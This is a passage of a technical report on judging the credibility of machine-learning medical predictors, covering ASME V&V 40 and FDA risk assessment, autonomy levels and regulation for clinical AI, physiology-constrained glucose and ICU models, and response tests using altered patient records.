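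*Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* (Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues, 2025) shows why a limit on the worst error matters. The paper tests a machine learning model trained to stand in for a mechanistic simulation of hip fracture by predicting how much the thigh bone deforms in a fall. It sets a limit of 1,300 microstrain, a unit of deformation, on the largest error, based on how well the original simulation sorts patients by risk. The model's typical error was 194 microstrain and its largest was 1,282, so it passed narrowly. The typical error alone would not have revealed how close the model came to the limit. The reference values came from the simulation, not from real bones, so the example illustrates the procedure more than it supports the model.

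### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging medical simulations. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation, which compares the model's output with the real world. The FDA built on the standard in guidance it issued in November 2023.

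Both rest on model risk, the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. Model risk has two parts:

- Model influence is how much weight the output carries compared with other information. It is low if a clinician has several other sources, and high if the output alone determines the treatment.
- Decision consequence is the harm that would follow from a wrong decision, taking account of both its severity and its probability. It depends only on the decision, so a better model does not reduce it.

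Developers place the two on a grid to find an overall risk, which they use to decide how rigorous each part of the evidence must be. For the number of test samples, the levels might be one sample, several, or enough for statistical conclusions. A medium risk would justify the middle level.

The FDA's process has nine steps. In the first three, the developer states the question, states the context of use and assesses the risk. In the next three, the developer plans how to gather evidence and argues that this evidence would be sufficient. The FDA encourages developers to discuss both with the agency before they begin gathering it. In the last three, the developer carries out the plan, judges whether the results support the intended use, and writes a report.

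The method requires developers to put their argument for a level of rigour in writing, where a reviewer can challenge it. It does not turn evidence into a score. Developers can argue for less rigour than the risk suggests, and FDA staff said in the webinar that the justification is sometimes somewhat subjective.

### Why the method suits mechanistic models better

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built from physical or physiological principles, but not standalone machine learning. For a hybrid model, the FDA advises developers to separate the mechanistic and data-trained parts as far as they can, then apply the guidance to the first and other FDA resources to the second. That is hard to do when the two parts were fitted jointly, and FDA staff acknowledged that hybrids need more specific guidance.

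Verification is one reason for the divide. The equations in a mechanistic model encode knowledge that other scientists have tested, so confirming that the software implements them correctly gives some reason to trust the model. But software can run a data-trained model correctly even when the model has wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose.

Viceconti and colleagues identify a deeper difference in how the inputs are chosen. Mechanistic knowledge should ensure that a model includes everything that matters to the result. If it does, patients with similar inputs should have similar outcomes at any hospital, and we can learn something about the next site from a test at one. Developers of a data-trained model choose inputs that help predict the outcome in one set of records, so a factor that hardly varied in those records will look useless.

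Suppose nobody in a glucose model's training data took steroids, which raise glucose. The developers see no benefit from a steroid input, so they drop it. At a clinic where many patients take steroids, two people with identical inputs can have very different glucose levels, and the developers could not have learned this from the original test results. Viceconti and colleagues conclude that testing makes a data-trained or hybrid model credible only for the conditions tested. They recommend starting with a narrow context of use, widening it as developers collect evidence from new settings, and retesting the model periodically after release.

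They also concede that the contrast is partly idealized. Many mechanistic models leave out large parts of human physiology that their builders assume do not matter, and a glucose simulator without steroids in its equations would fail at the same clinic. But a reader could see from the equations that steroids are missing.

V&V 40 therefore remains useful for data-trained models, but mainly for its first three steps, because the question, the context of use and the risk do not depend on how the model was built. Viceconti and colleagues extend the later steps too, for example by changing each input by 1 per cent and checking that the output does not jump. A model that wrongly predicts a 10 mg/dL rise in glucose for every unit of insulin would pass that check, because its output changes smoothly. Developers also need to test whether the response has the right direction and size.

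### One forecaster used in two ways

Consider the invented alarm again, alongside a calculator that uses the same forecaster to choose mealtime insulin.

The alarm has moderate influence, because the wearer can check her glucose before acting. A false alarm may wake her or lead her to eat a snack she doesn't need. A missed low can be serious, but if her sensor keeps its ordinary low-glucose alarm, she is no less protected than before. Medium risk is a reasonable rating, though the risk would rise if the new alarm replaced the old one, or if she slept more soundly because she trusted it.

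The calculator's output becomes the dose, so its influence is high. An overdose of insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so the consequence is high too.

The same error also does different damage in the alarm and the calculator. Suppose the forecast is 60 mg/dL too high, about the typical two-hour error of the neural networks that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. If the wearer's glucose is heading for 200 and the forecast is 260, the alarm correctly stays silent, because both are far above 70. The calculator aims for 110 and assumes that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. To bring 260 down to 110, it gives 150 ÷ 40 = 3.75 units. She needs only 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 units to come down from 200, so her glucose falls to 50. The alarm needs accurate forecasts near its threshold, while the calculator needs them across the whole range of glucose levels at which people take insulin.

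Neither ASME nor the FDA prescribes a list of evidence for these two products. Following their reasoning, a developer would need at least this:

| Evidence | Low-glucose alarm | Dose calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lows caught, minutes of warning and false alarms per day, with separate figures for nights and the hours after insulin | Forecast error at all glucose levels and for doses other than the usual one |
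| Model response | A recent insulin dose raises the predicted risk of a low | Correct direction, size and timing for insulin and food, including combinations that are rare in the records |
| Testing | Records from new patients and clinics, then live use | The same records, simulated patients given altered doses, then a supervised trial |
| Users | What wearers do after true, false and missing alarms | How often users notice and reject a wrong dose |
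| Safeguards | The sensor's ordinary alarm stays on | A maximum dose, and no dose when glucose is low or readings are missing |

The calculator still lacks evidence, however well the alarm performs. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the network with the smaller forecast error produced worse doses. Writing "not for dosing" in the alarm's context of use will not stop wearers from taking insulin in response to a high forecast, but showing a warning without the predicted number might make them less likely to do so.

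### How much the software may do by itself

The same model can run in a calculator that suggests 4 units of insulin and in a pump that delivers them. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes five levels of autonomy to separate such cases. This report adds the insulin examples below as illustrations.

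| Level | Name | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows recent glucose readings and the dosing guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests 4 units |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order for 4 units, which a nurse must approve |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Adjusts the pump within fixed limits, with nobody approving each change |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs treatment over weeks and adapts its own plan |

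The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, and a person must give explicit, informed approval in each case. At A3, the software starts to act without case-by-case approval. A level applies to one task in one workflow, so a single product can be at A1 for insulin and A3 for sending reminders.

A model's autonomy and its influence on decisions overlap but are not the same. At A2, a nurse who approves 60 orders an hour without reading them gives the model nearly as much influence as it would have at A3. Liu and Liu therefore record influence on the decision separately from the authority to act. They also propose a written record of what the software may do and under what conditions, and a safety case, a structured argument linking that authority to evidence from where the software is used. If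 those conditions are no longer met, the software should lose some or all of its authority. The scheme is still a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same levels. Their examples do not show that delegated action is safe.

Sources disagree about how far up the scale medicine should go. In *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), PHTI places most commercial products on the lower two levels of a four-level scale and argues that clinical AI will deliver its full value only with progress towards supervised and full autonomy. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. Policymakers already face this choice. According to LaRocco, Tan and colleagues in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), the US bill H.R. 238 and a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah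 both provide for AI that prescribes medication.

### What the law requires before release

In the United States, the context of use helps to determine whether software is a medical device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision support from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, dates from 29 January 2026 and explains how the agency reads the law. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

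1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

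A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. Software that uses laboratory glucose results to list next steps for a patient with pre-diabetes can therefore fall outside the definition of a device. At a March 2026 town hall on the guidance, the FDA gave two examples close to the invented products. Software that checks sensor readings every 30 minutes for possible low glucose and notifies a clinician is a device and fails all four criteria. A calculator that tells a patient how much mealtime insulin to take is also a device, because it advises a patient and supports an urgent decision. Closed-loop systems face further rules.

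The time frame of a prediction can affect whether the FDA enforces device requirements. The agency does not intend to enforce them when a risk score is the only clinically appropriate output and the software meets the other criteria. That can cover a score for future cardiovascular events based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does not cover the agency's example of the same score for the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have too little time to consider the basis of the advice. A sepsis alarm is a device for a similar reason.

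The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended users and patients, explaining the algorithm in plain language, describing the data and validation results, and flagging missing or unexpected inputs for each patient. A language model can qualify if it gives clinicians enough information to review. Developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but the agency does not specify how. A product that meets all four criteria is exempt from FDA oversight as a device, so a hospital that buys one should ask for the validation evidence.

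In the US, a product can fall outside device regulation if users can review its advice, whereas the European Union's AI Act adds human oversight to the requirements for products the EU already regulates. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the article sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong advice.

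A medical device that contains AI generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. The oversight duty for high-risk AI does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing EU safety law, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

### Can a clinician review the advice?

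The FDA's fourth criterion and a low rating for model influence both rest on the assumption that a clinician can judge the software's advice, which is reasonable in some cases. Clinicians have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient looks or what she ate an hour ago. A doctor who knows that a tool was tested only on adults can disregard it for a child. In the pneumonia project, doctors could read a rule that treated asthma as protective, so they recognised that it was dangerous.

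They could not have read the neural network in the same project, and a single recommendation shows even less. A doctor who sees "6 units" for one patient cannot tell whether the model would have suggested 5 or 9 had the patient's glucose been higher. If 6 is a plausible dose, the advice looks ordinary even when the model responds wrongly to glucose. Explaining the algorithm in general terms does not solve this, because even the developers may not know how the model responds.

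Time is a second obstacle. The FDA states that automation bias increases when a situation demands urgent action. Checking takes effort even without urgency, and Jialin Liu, writing about generative AI, warns that this burden may draw physicians' attention away from their own reasoning. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on others, which could cut review time. But this removes the human check from the delegated cases, so the rule for selecting them needs its own validation.

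Doctors could review a model's advice more effectively if they knew how uncertain each prediction was and why. LaRocco and colleagues point out that some regulatory guidelines suggest measures of average performance but do not require calibrated confidence for each prediction, or a way to distinguish uncertainty caused by the model's limits from real clinical ambiguity. If the model was trained on few patients like this one, the doctor should give its advice less weight. If the evidence is finely balanced for any observer, she might order another test or ask what the patient prefers.

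A developer can reasonably rely on review to catch errors that the named user could recognise with the information and time available. A nurse can catch a recommendation of insulin for a patient whose glucose is already 60, but she is unlikely to catch a dose that is 1.5 units too large because of a forecasting error she cannot see. For errors of the second kind, the developer should rate the model's influence as high, even if the output is labelled advisory. The developer should also measure how often users follow such wrong advice before claiming that their review makes the tool safe.

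## Build known physiology into the model

Developers can prevent some wrong responses by building known physiology into a model before they fit it to records. The simplest way is to prepare the inputs so that they follow the body's timing. Developers can also fix the direction of an effect, penalise forecasts that break known equations, or start from the equations and let a neural network correct them. Each method adds more physiology than the one before, but does not always give a stronger guarantee. For example, fixing the direction of an effect can make it hold in every forecast, while a network trained with a penalty may still break an equation if the penalty is small enough.

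### Prepare the inputs

If a woman injects 4 units of insulin at noon, the raw data contain the number 4 at noon and zeros for the rest of the day. But the insulin enters her blood gradually, and its level there rises, peaks and falls. Developers can replace the single number with an estimate of that level over time. They can do the same for food by assuming, for example, that the gut absorbs nothing for 15 minutes and then 0.5 grams of carbohydrate a minute. If a meal contains 50 grams, 30 grams are then still unabsorbed after 55 minutes.

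Ghimire, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Physiology-Guided Blood Glucose Predictive Model Using Minimal Blood Glucose Dynamics*, tested such curves on the 12 people in the OhioT1DM dataset. With the past 24 hours of data as input, the curves cut an LSTM's 30-minute forecast error from 20.1 to 17.5 mg/dL. When the input covered only two hours, the error was 19.4 with the curves and 19.2 with the raw numbers. The fairest comparison is between the best result with the curves (17.5) and the best with the raw numbers (19.2), a gain of 1.7 mg/dL.

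Curves for insulin and food make the right timing easier for a network to learn, but it can still get the direction of their effects wrong. In the 2023 experiment on one woman's records, similar filters were enough to correct the direction of insulin's effect. In other records, the two curves may rise and fall so closely together that the network can't separate their effects. The curves also depend on assumptions about absorption. A curve that assumes the same speed for all food will be inaccurate, because pizza is usually absorbed more slowly than juice.

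### Fix the direction of an effect

A developer can build a model whose forecast cannot respond to an input in the wrong direction. In a simple linear model, she can write the effect of one unit of insulin as −exp(*θ*) and fit *θ* during training. Because exp(*θ*) is always positive, insulin lowers the forecast for any value of *θ*. In a neural network, she can get a similar result by allowing only positive weights on every path from an input to the output.

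This constraint does not determine the size of the effect. The invented patient described earlier always takes 0.08 units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL. The constraint excludes the model in which a unit raises glucose by 10, but allows the one in which a unit lowers it by only 15, which fits her meals just as well. To lower her glucose by 90, a calculator using that model would give 6 units. Those units would actually lower it by 240, which could kill her if she started at 200.

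In intensive care, patients receive many drugs at once. Because of confounding by treatment, the records link vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, with low pressure. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, a preprint, wrote 70 rules about how 28 drugs change heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. The rules give only directions, because the researchers do not trust confounded records to supply the sizes. In simplified form, their model works like this:

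1. It forecasts the next vital signs with the recorded doses.
2. It makes the same forecast with the doses set to zero.
3. It subtracts the second forecast from the first to get the drugs' estimated effect.
4. If the effect on a vital sign goes against the rules, it sets that effect to zero.
5. It adds the corrected effects back and carries the result into the next step.

Suppose the model forecasts a mean blood pressure of 66 with norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and 70 without it. The estimated effect is −4, which breaks the rule that norepinephrine raises pressure. The model therefore changes the effect to 0 and the forecast with norepinephrine to 70. This removes the wrong effect, but the network still has to learn the size of the correct one from the data.

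To test the rules, Xu and colleagues fitted models to patients with either very high or very low vasopressor exposure and tested them on the opposite group. The table shows the average error across nine vital-sign measurements, each in its own units.

| Where the rules act | Ordinary test | After a change in vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.95 | 11.15 |
| As a penalty during training | 7.90 | 11.10 |
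| On the final forecast only | 7.92 | 9.65 |
| Inside the model at every step | 7.95 | 9.42 |
| No model, last reading repeated | 10.57 | 10.83 |

Errors in the right-hand column are higher partly because the training groups were smaller, so the fair comparison is within each column. When vasopressor use changed, the model without rules did worse than repeating the last reading, and the penalty barely helped. Correcting the final forecast brought most of the improvement, and moving the correction inside the model added a little more. None of these changes noticeably reduced accuracy in the ordinary test.

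The researchers also removed the doses from the inputs to see which way the forecasts moved. The direction agreed with the rules in 86 per cent of cases for the full model and 46 per cent for the model without rules. Because the same rules were used to constrain the model and to test it, the lower forecasting error is better evidence of a real improvement, though it too comes from past records. The rules set a direction for only 13 per cent of the readings tested. They set none when, for example, a vasopressor and a sedative push blood pressure in opposite directions.

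### When one direction is wrong

Fixing the direction in which a prediction can change as an input rises is safe only if that direction is right across the input's whole range. Suppose developers know that very high blood pressure is dangerous, so they require the predicted risk of death never to fall as systolic pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat) rises. These invented figures are for a hospital where very low pressure is also dangerous.

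| Systolic pressure | Patients | Deaths | Observed risk | Closest risk the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 7.8% |
| 120 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 200 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15% |

The rule forbids a higher risk at 70 than at 120, so the model's best fit gives both groups the same risk, which is 70 deaths among 900 patients, or 7.8 per cent. This is about a quarter of the true risk for a patient in shock. The total number of deaths would not reveal the fault, because the model predicts 70 + 15 = 85 deaths and 85 patients died. Reversing the rule would move the problem to patients at 200, who would share a risk of 6.1 per cent with those at 120.

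One repair is to replace blood pressure with two inputs, how far it is below 90 and how far it is above 140, and require risk to rise with each. Someone then has to justify those limits, and a person with long-standing high blood pressure may need a lower limit above 90. Another repair is to constrain a drug's effect on blood pressure instead of blood pressure's effect on risk. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure whether the pressure starts at 70 or 200, although the rise helps only at 70. The rules that Xu and colleagues wrote are all of this second type.

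### The minimal glucose model

Equations can describe the size and timing of a response as well as its direction. Physiologist Richard Bergman and his colleagues developed the minimal model, one of the simplest for glucose, around 1980. It has two equations:

d*G*/d*t* = −*p*₁(*G* − *G*b) − *X* × *G* + *Ra*/*V*G

d*X*/d*t* = −*p*₂ × *X* + *p*₃(*I* − *I*b)

The expressions d*G*/d*t* and d*X*/d*t* are the rates at which *G* and *X* change over time. The other symbols are:

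- *G* is the glucose level in the blood plasma, and *G*b is its baseline.
- *X* is insulin action, the delayed effect of insulin on the tissues.
- *I* is the insulin level in the plasma, and *I*b is its baseline.
- *Ra* is the rate at which glucose from food enters the plasma.
- *V*G is the volume through which that glucose spreads.
- *p*₁ is how strongly glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin.
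- *p*₂ is how fast insulin action fades.
- *p*₃ is how strongly insulin above baseline builds up insulin action.

Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 200 mg/dL, a baseline of 120 and no food to absorb, and that *p*₁ and *X* are both 0.01 per minute. Her glucose falls by 0.01 × 80 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.8 mg/dL per minute. If *X* doubles, it falls by 4.8 mg/dL per minute. As long as *p*₃ is positive, extra insulin increases *X*, and a larger *X* lowers glucose. The second equation also produces the delay, because *X* builds up gradually after an injection and persists after the insulin has left the plasma.

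The model needs further equations to turn an injection into *I* and a meal into *Ra*. It also has no terms for exercise, stress or illness.

### Penalise forecasts that break the equations

A physiology-informed neural network makes its own forecasts, but training penalises it when they depart from known equations:

total error = forecast error + *ω* × (network's rate of change − equation's rate of change)²

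The weight *ω* sets how heavily the network is penalized for disagreeing with the equations. If the minimal model gives a fall of 2.8 mg/dL per minute and the network gives a rise of 1, the gap is 3.8 and the penalty is its square times *ω*, or about 14.4 × *ω*. If *ω* is small, a closer fit to misleading records can outweigh that penalty, but a large *ω* makes the network copy any mistakes in the equations.

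In *Personalized Blood Glucose Prediction Using Physiology-Informed Machine Learning* (2026), the group behind the input curves later built such a network, again with the 12 OhioT1DM participants. They first trained two networks to reproduce standard equations for how the body absorbs insulin and food. They then connected these to a third network that forecasts glucose, and trained all three together for each patient. Five physiological constants, such as how fast the body clears insulin, could change to suit the patient.

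The physiology-informed network predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead with lower error than a plain network for all 12 patients, by 0.34 to 3.98 mg/dL. At 60 minutes, it had lower error for eight of them. But the plain network received only past glucose, not insulin or meal data, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than the equations. The physiology-informed network was less accurate at 30 minutes than the best data-trained model in the comparison, with an error of 16.08 mg/dL compared with 13.27.

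Its response to insulin was in the right direction but sometimes tiny. Adding 5 units without food lowered one patient's forecast from 102 to 87 mg/dL and another's from 136 to 134. Insulin acts for hours, so some of the effect would come after the forecast ends. The response may also be small because the penalty, as the paper defines it, covers the absorption of insulin and food but not the last step, from insulin in the blood to glucose, where a network can still learn almost any response.

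### Let a network correct the equations

A hybrid model can keep the equations and add a learned term for whatever they miss. With the minimal model as its core, the glucose equation becomes:

d*G*/d*t* = −*p*₁(*G* − *G*b) − *X* × *G* + *Ra*/*V*G + *f*(*G*, *X*, context)

Here *f* is a neural network, and the context might include heart rate and time of day. The network could learn, for instance, that this patient's glucose rises every morning before breakfast.

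The learned term *f* could also cancel the physiology. If training produces *f* = 1.5 × *X* × *G*, adding it to the known insulin term, −*X* × *G*, gives +0.5 × *X* × *G*, and the model predicts that insulin raises glucose. The model still contains the correct equation, but that equation no longer determines the forecast. Training can produce such a term when the records don't separate the effects of insulin from those of food.

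Developers can reduce this risk by leaving insulin out of the inputs to *f*, or by fitting the core first, freezing it and training *f* only on the remaining error. They can also let the network adjust *p*₃ within positive limits instead of adding a term. Insulin then always lowers glucose, but by an amount that can vary with exercise or time of day. None of these measures prevents every mistake. If a patient often forgets to log lunch, the network may learn that glucose rises at one o'clock and forecast a rise on a day when she eats nothing.

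Hybrids can easily lose the right response to a changed input, as Bob Junyi Zou and colleagues showed in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (2024). They used data from 143 exercise sessions by 78 people with type 1 diabetes to forecast glucose for the half hour after exercise. They also gave each model sets of three altered inputs, such as 0, 50 or 100 grams of added carbohydrate, and checked whether it predicted the highest average glucose for the correct one. The hybrids generally forecast better than purely mechanistic or data-trained models, but they did worse on this second test as their learned parts became more flexible. Most of the hybrid and data-trained models did no better on it than guessing, which would be wrong two thirds of the time.

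Zou and colleagues then added these rankings to the training:

total error = (1 − *α*) × forecast error + *α* × ranking error

The ranking error falls as the forecast for the correct option rises relative to the others. Each option gets a share proportional to exp(*φ* × forecast), where *φ* controls how much small differences count, and the ranking error is minus the logarithm of the correct option's share. If *φ* is 0.1 and a model wrongly forecasts averages of 150, 145 and 140 mg/dL for 0, 50 and 100 grams, the correct option, 100 grams, gets a share of 0.19 and the error is 1.68. If the forecasts are instead 140, 145 and 150, its share is 0.51 and the error is 0.68.

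With this addition, the hybrids chose wrongly far less often, and their forecasting accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of *α*. The data-trained models also improved, but their accuracy was more sensitive to *α*. Training still helped when the researchers deliberately corrupted up to 20 per cent of the rankings. The method encourages correct rankings but doesn't guarantee them, and a model can rank every option correctly yet be useless for dosing because it gets the size of the effects wrong, for example by predicting that 100 grams of carbohydrate raises glucose by 3 mg/dL.

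Some models separate the effect of treatment without using physiological equations. Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Learning Response-Aware Patient Dynamics for Respiratory Support*, forecast six hours of vital signs and related measurements for intensive care patients receiving oxygen or help with breathing:

predicted change = baseline change + change associated with support

Training pushes the support part towards zero when patients breathe room air. The full model, which also feeds each predicted change into the next step, had a mean squared error of 0.266 in patients from the same institution, compared with 0.270 for a simpler version. At another institution, the errors were 0.775 and 0.778, respectively. Adding only the support part raised the error there to 0.814.

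Lu and Nemati state that the support part is not a causal effect. Patients on stronger support are usually sicker and receive other treatments, so their deterioration can end up in the part labelled as support. Without a rule or equation for what oxygen does, the model can still learn that oxygen harms patients, even with the split.

### Digital twins and medical world models

A medical world model represents a patient's current state and predicts how it will change. In more advanced versions, the user can choose a treatment, and the model repeats the prediction from each new state to simulate a whole course of illness. A digital twin is a model of one patient that is updated with new measurements. It may use equations, a learned world model or both. A simple twin for the woman with diabetes could be the minimal model, with software refitting its constants every week.

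Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of such models in July 2026 for their review, *Medical world models in healthcare*. They screened 1,455 records and assembled 300 sources. Only 14 were studies that met their strict definition, which required a test of a learned model of how a patient or environment changes over time. Most of the others provided background on methods, data and regulation. The researchers found early evidence that these models can forecast and compare treatments, but most studies used past records, covered one narrow task or had not reached patients.

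Fan and colleagues warn that better generators make it easier to produce courses of illness that look plausible but are not clinically valid. Suppose a simulation shows a patient's mean blood pressure rising from 60 to 72 mmHg within an hour on norepinephrine and drifting to 58 without it. Both courses would look plausible on a chart. But if her pressure would reach only 63 on the drug, the simulation greatly overstates the benefit. Her record can be used to check only one of the two courses, because she either received the drug or did not.

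A model can even produce a plausible course of illness without taking treatment into account. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park, Sivaraman and Perer of 81 models that predicted the course of sepsis. Replacing the recorded doses with zeros or shuffling them at random barely changed the prediction error. Such a model could generate a realistic chart for any dose, but a doctor couldn't learn which dose to give by comparing two of its charts.

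Errors also accumulate when a model builds on its own predictions. In the sign-constrained model, the average error rose from 8.52 one step ahead to 10.28 eight steps ahead, the best result of any model tested. Repeating the last step many times can produce a long, smooth simulation whose later part has little support from data. Fan and colleagues therefore ask for uncertainty estimates that cover the whole course, sound causal assumptions, and tests at several hospitals before anyone uses these models to choose treatment.

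### What can go wrong with the physiology

Building the wrong physiology into a model can be worse than building in none. With the correct rules, the sign-constrained model reduced the error after changes in dosing by about 20 per cent relative to repeating the last reading. It reduced the error by about 5 per cent without rules and about 2 per cent with half the rules reversed. With all of them reversed, the error rose by about 6 per cent. Developers cannot avoid this problem by inferring the directions of drug effects from the same records. When Xu and colleagues tried, the directions matched pharmacology for only 48 per cent of the drug effects, no better than chance.

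A textbook rule can also be wrong for a particular patient. One of the 70 rules is that metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, lowers blood pressure. But if a very fast rhythm leaves the heart too little time to fill, slowing it can raise the pressure. Equations can be incomplete too. The UVA/Padova simulator ranked some of the altered inputs in the exercise study wrongly because it lacks some of the processes that matter during exercise.

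Another problem is that glucose readings from one patient often cannot determine the constants in the equations. If a developer doubles every insulin level in the minimal model and halves *p*₃, *X* and the whole glucose curve stay the same. This ambiguity does not affect the dose, because only the product of the insulin level and *p*₃ matters. Collinearity between insulin and food is more serious, because an error about the strength of insulin changes the dose. Developers can narrow the range of possible constants by recording some insulin doses without food, borrowing values from other patients or using fewer constants. Zou and colleagues replaced the full simulator, which has 53 adjustable constants, with a smaller one, and their hybrids performed about as well.

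Constants may be wrong even when training reaches them repeatedly. The 2026 glucose network arrived at nearly the same values from different learning rates, which its developers take as a sign that the values are physiologically meaningful. They attribute one patient's high glucose to slow stomach emptying, because the patient's minimum emptying rate was 0.0104, and suggest adjusting the timing of insulin. But that rate is higher than the published value of 0.006 from which training began, and the study did not measure stomach emptying. The error is more obvious in Xu and colleagues' model, where the time constant for norepinephrine's action was set by training and came out at 4.7 hours, though the drug's half-life is about two minutes.

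Building physiology into a model does not always reduce its accuracy. The sign rules left the error on familiar patients unchanged, while the 2026 glucose network's error was 2.81 mg/dL higher than its best competitor's. Its developers consider this loss acceptable because clinicians can interpret the network's constants, but that argument depends on how reliable the constants are. A small loss is easier to defend if tests show that the model responds better to changed doses. The loss may even be a good sign if the plain network's advantage comes from unlogged snacks.

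### When to use a plain data-trained model

A model trained only on data is often better for forecasts under usual care. A hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need tomorrow can use staff activity and past treatment as predictors without knowing what any drug does. Physiological equations would add work and new assumptions.

Learning from data alone is the natural choice where no useful equations exist. No one can write equations for how pneumonia determines each pixel of a chest X-ray, so large sets of labelled images are a better starting point for a network. A fixed rule about the direction of an effect may do more harm than good if experts disagree about that direction, or if it differs between patients who look the same in the data.

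Fixing the direction of well-established effects is a sensible minimum for a model that will help choose doses. Equations are worth adding when developers have enough varied data to fit them. But Ghimire and colleagues cite a 2023 study of glucose models in which personalised equations predicted better than both data-trained and hybrid models. Developers should therefore compare a hybrid with each of its parts, both on accuracy and on how it responds to changed inputs. If they keep the purely data-trained model because it forecasts best, they should not let users enter planned doses.

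## Test how the model responds to altered patients

A response test takes a real patient's record, changes one or more inputs, and checks whether the model's output moves in the direction, and by roughly the amount, that physiology predicts. Unlike SHAP, which divides a forecast among the patient's actual inputs, a response test shows how the model handles values the patient never had. The tester only has to submit records and read the outputs, so a hospital can test a product without seeing its code if the vendor allows it.

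### Running the test

1. Choose real baseline patients who fit the context of use and whose records the developers did not use for training.
2. For each input, write down the expected direction, shape and rough size of the response, and set a pass mark.
3. Change one input in steps across its range and leave everything else alone.
4. Change linked inputs together, as they would change in a body.
5. Ask clinicians to check the altered patients without seeing the model's output, and remove the impossible ones.
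6. Run the model, count the baseline patients for whom it passes, and study the failures.

Testers have to set their expectations before they see the results, because people can explain almost any curve afterwards. A tester who sees predicted risk fall as blood pressure rises to 200 could decide that such patients must have strong hearts.

The expectations should also state what care the patient receives. Staff usually treat a systolic pressure of 70 within minutes, so the risk of death under usual care may be much lower than the risk if nobody notices. An alarm is meant to make somebody notice, so its test should require a high score even if most such patients in the records survived.

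Changing one input alone can produce a patient who could not exist. Take a woman with a blood pressure of 118/72, where 72 is the diastolic pressure, the lowest point between heartbeats. If a tester lowers only the systolic pressure to 70, the peak of each beat is below the trough. Many records also contain the mean pressure, which is roughly

mean pressure = (systolic + 2 × diastolic) ÷ 3

A blood pressure of 118/72 gives a mean arterial pressure of about 87. A realistic altered version might be 70/40, with a mean of 50. If the tester leaves the mean at 87, the model receives one input that indicates shock and another that indicates health, and its answer is hard to interpret.

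Clinicians should judge each altered patient independently. If two of them disagree about whether the risk should rise, the tester cannot use that case to show that the model is wrong, and should either drop the case or accept a wider range of answers.

The pass mark should be based on the number of patients, not altered copies. A thousand altered copies of ten people still test the model on only ten people, because copies of one person share the same age, diagnoses and history. The average change can also mislead. If lower blood pressure adds 10 points to the predicted risk for half the patients and subtracts 10 for the rest, the average change is zero, and the model looks unresponsive even though it is dangerous for half of them.

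### A sweep of systolic pressure

Suppose a hospital tests an invented model that predicts death in intensive care and sounds an alarm at a risk of 20 per cent. Its inputs include systolic pressure, heart rate, urine output and lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, but not diastolic or mean pressure. One baseline patient is a 66-year-old man with pneumonia, a systolic pressure of 120 and a predicted risk of 6 per cent. Before running the model, the testers and two intensive-care doctors write down four expectations:

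- Between 100 and 140, changing pressure alone moves the risk by no more than 2 points.
- From 100 down to 70, changing pressure alone raises the risk at every step, by at least 5 points in total.
- From 140 up to 200, changing pressure alone never lowers the risk.
- At 70, with the linked signs changed too, the alarm sounds.

The doctors ask for only 5 points when only the blood pressure changes because a reading of 70 in a man who is otherwise well may be a measurement error. For the linked version at 70, they also raise his heart rate from 82 to 118 and his lactate from 1.1 to 4.5, and cut his urine output from 60 to 15 millilitres an hour. The last column of the table uses those changes but leaves his blood pressure at 120.

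| Systolic pressure | Pressure alone | Pressure and linked signs | Linked signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9% | 31% | 28% |
| 80 | 8% | 19% | 17% |
| 90 | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 6% | – | – |
| 120 (baseline) | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 140 | 6% | – | – |
| 180 | 5% | – | – |
| 200 | 4% | – | – |

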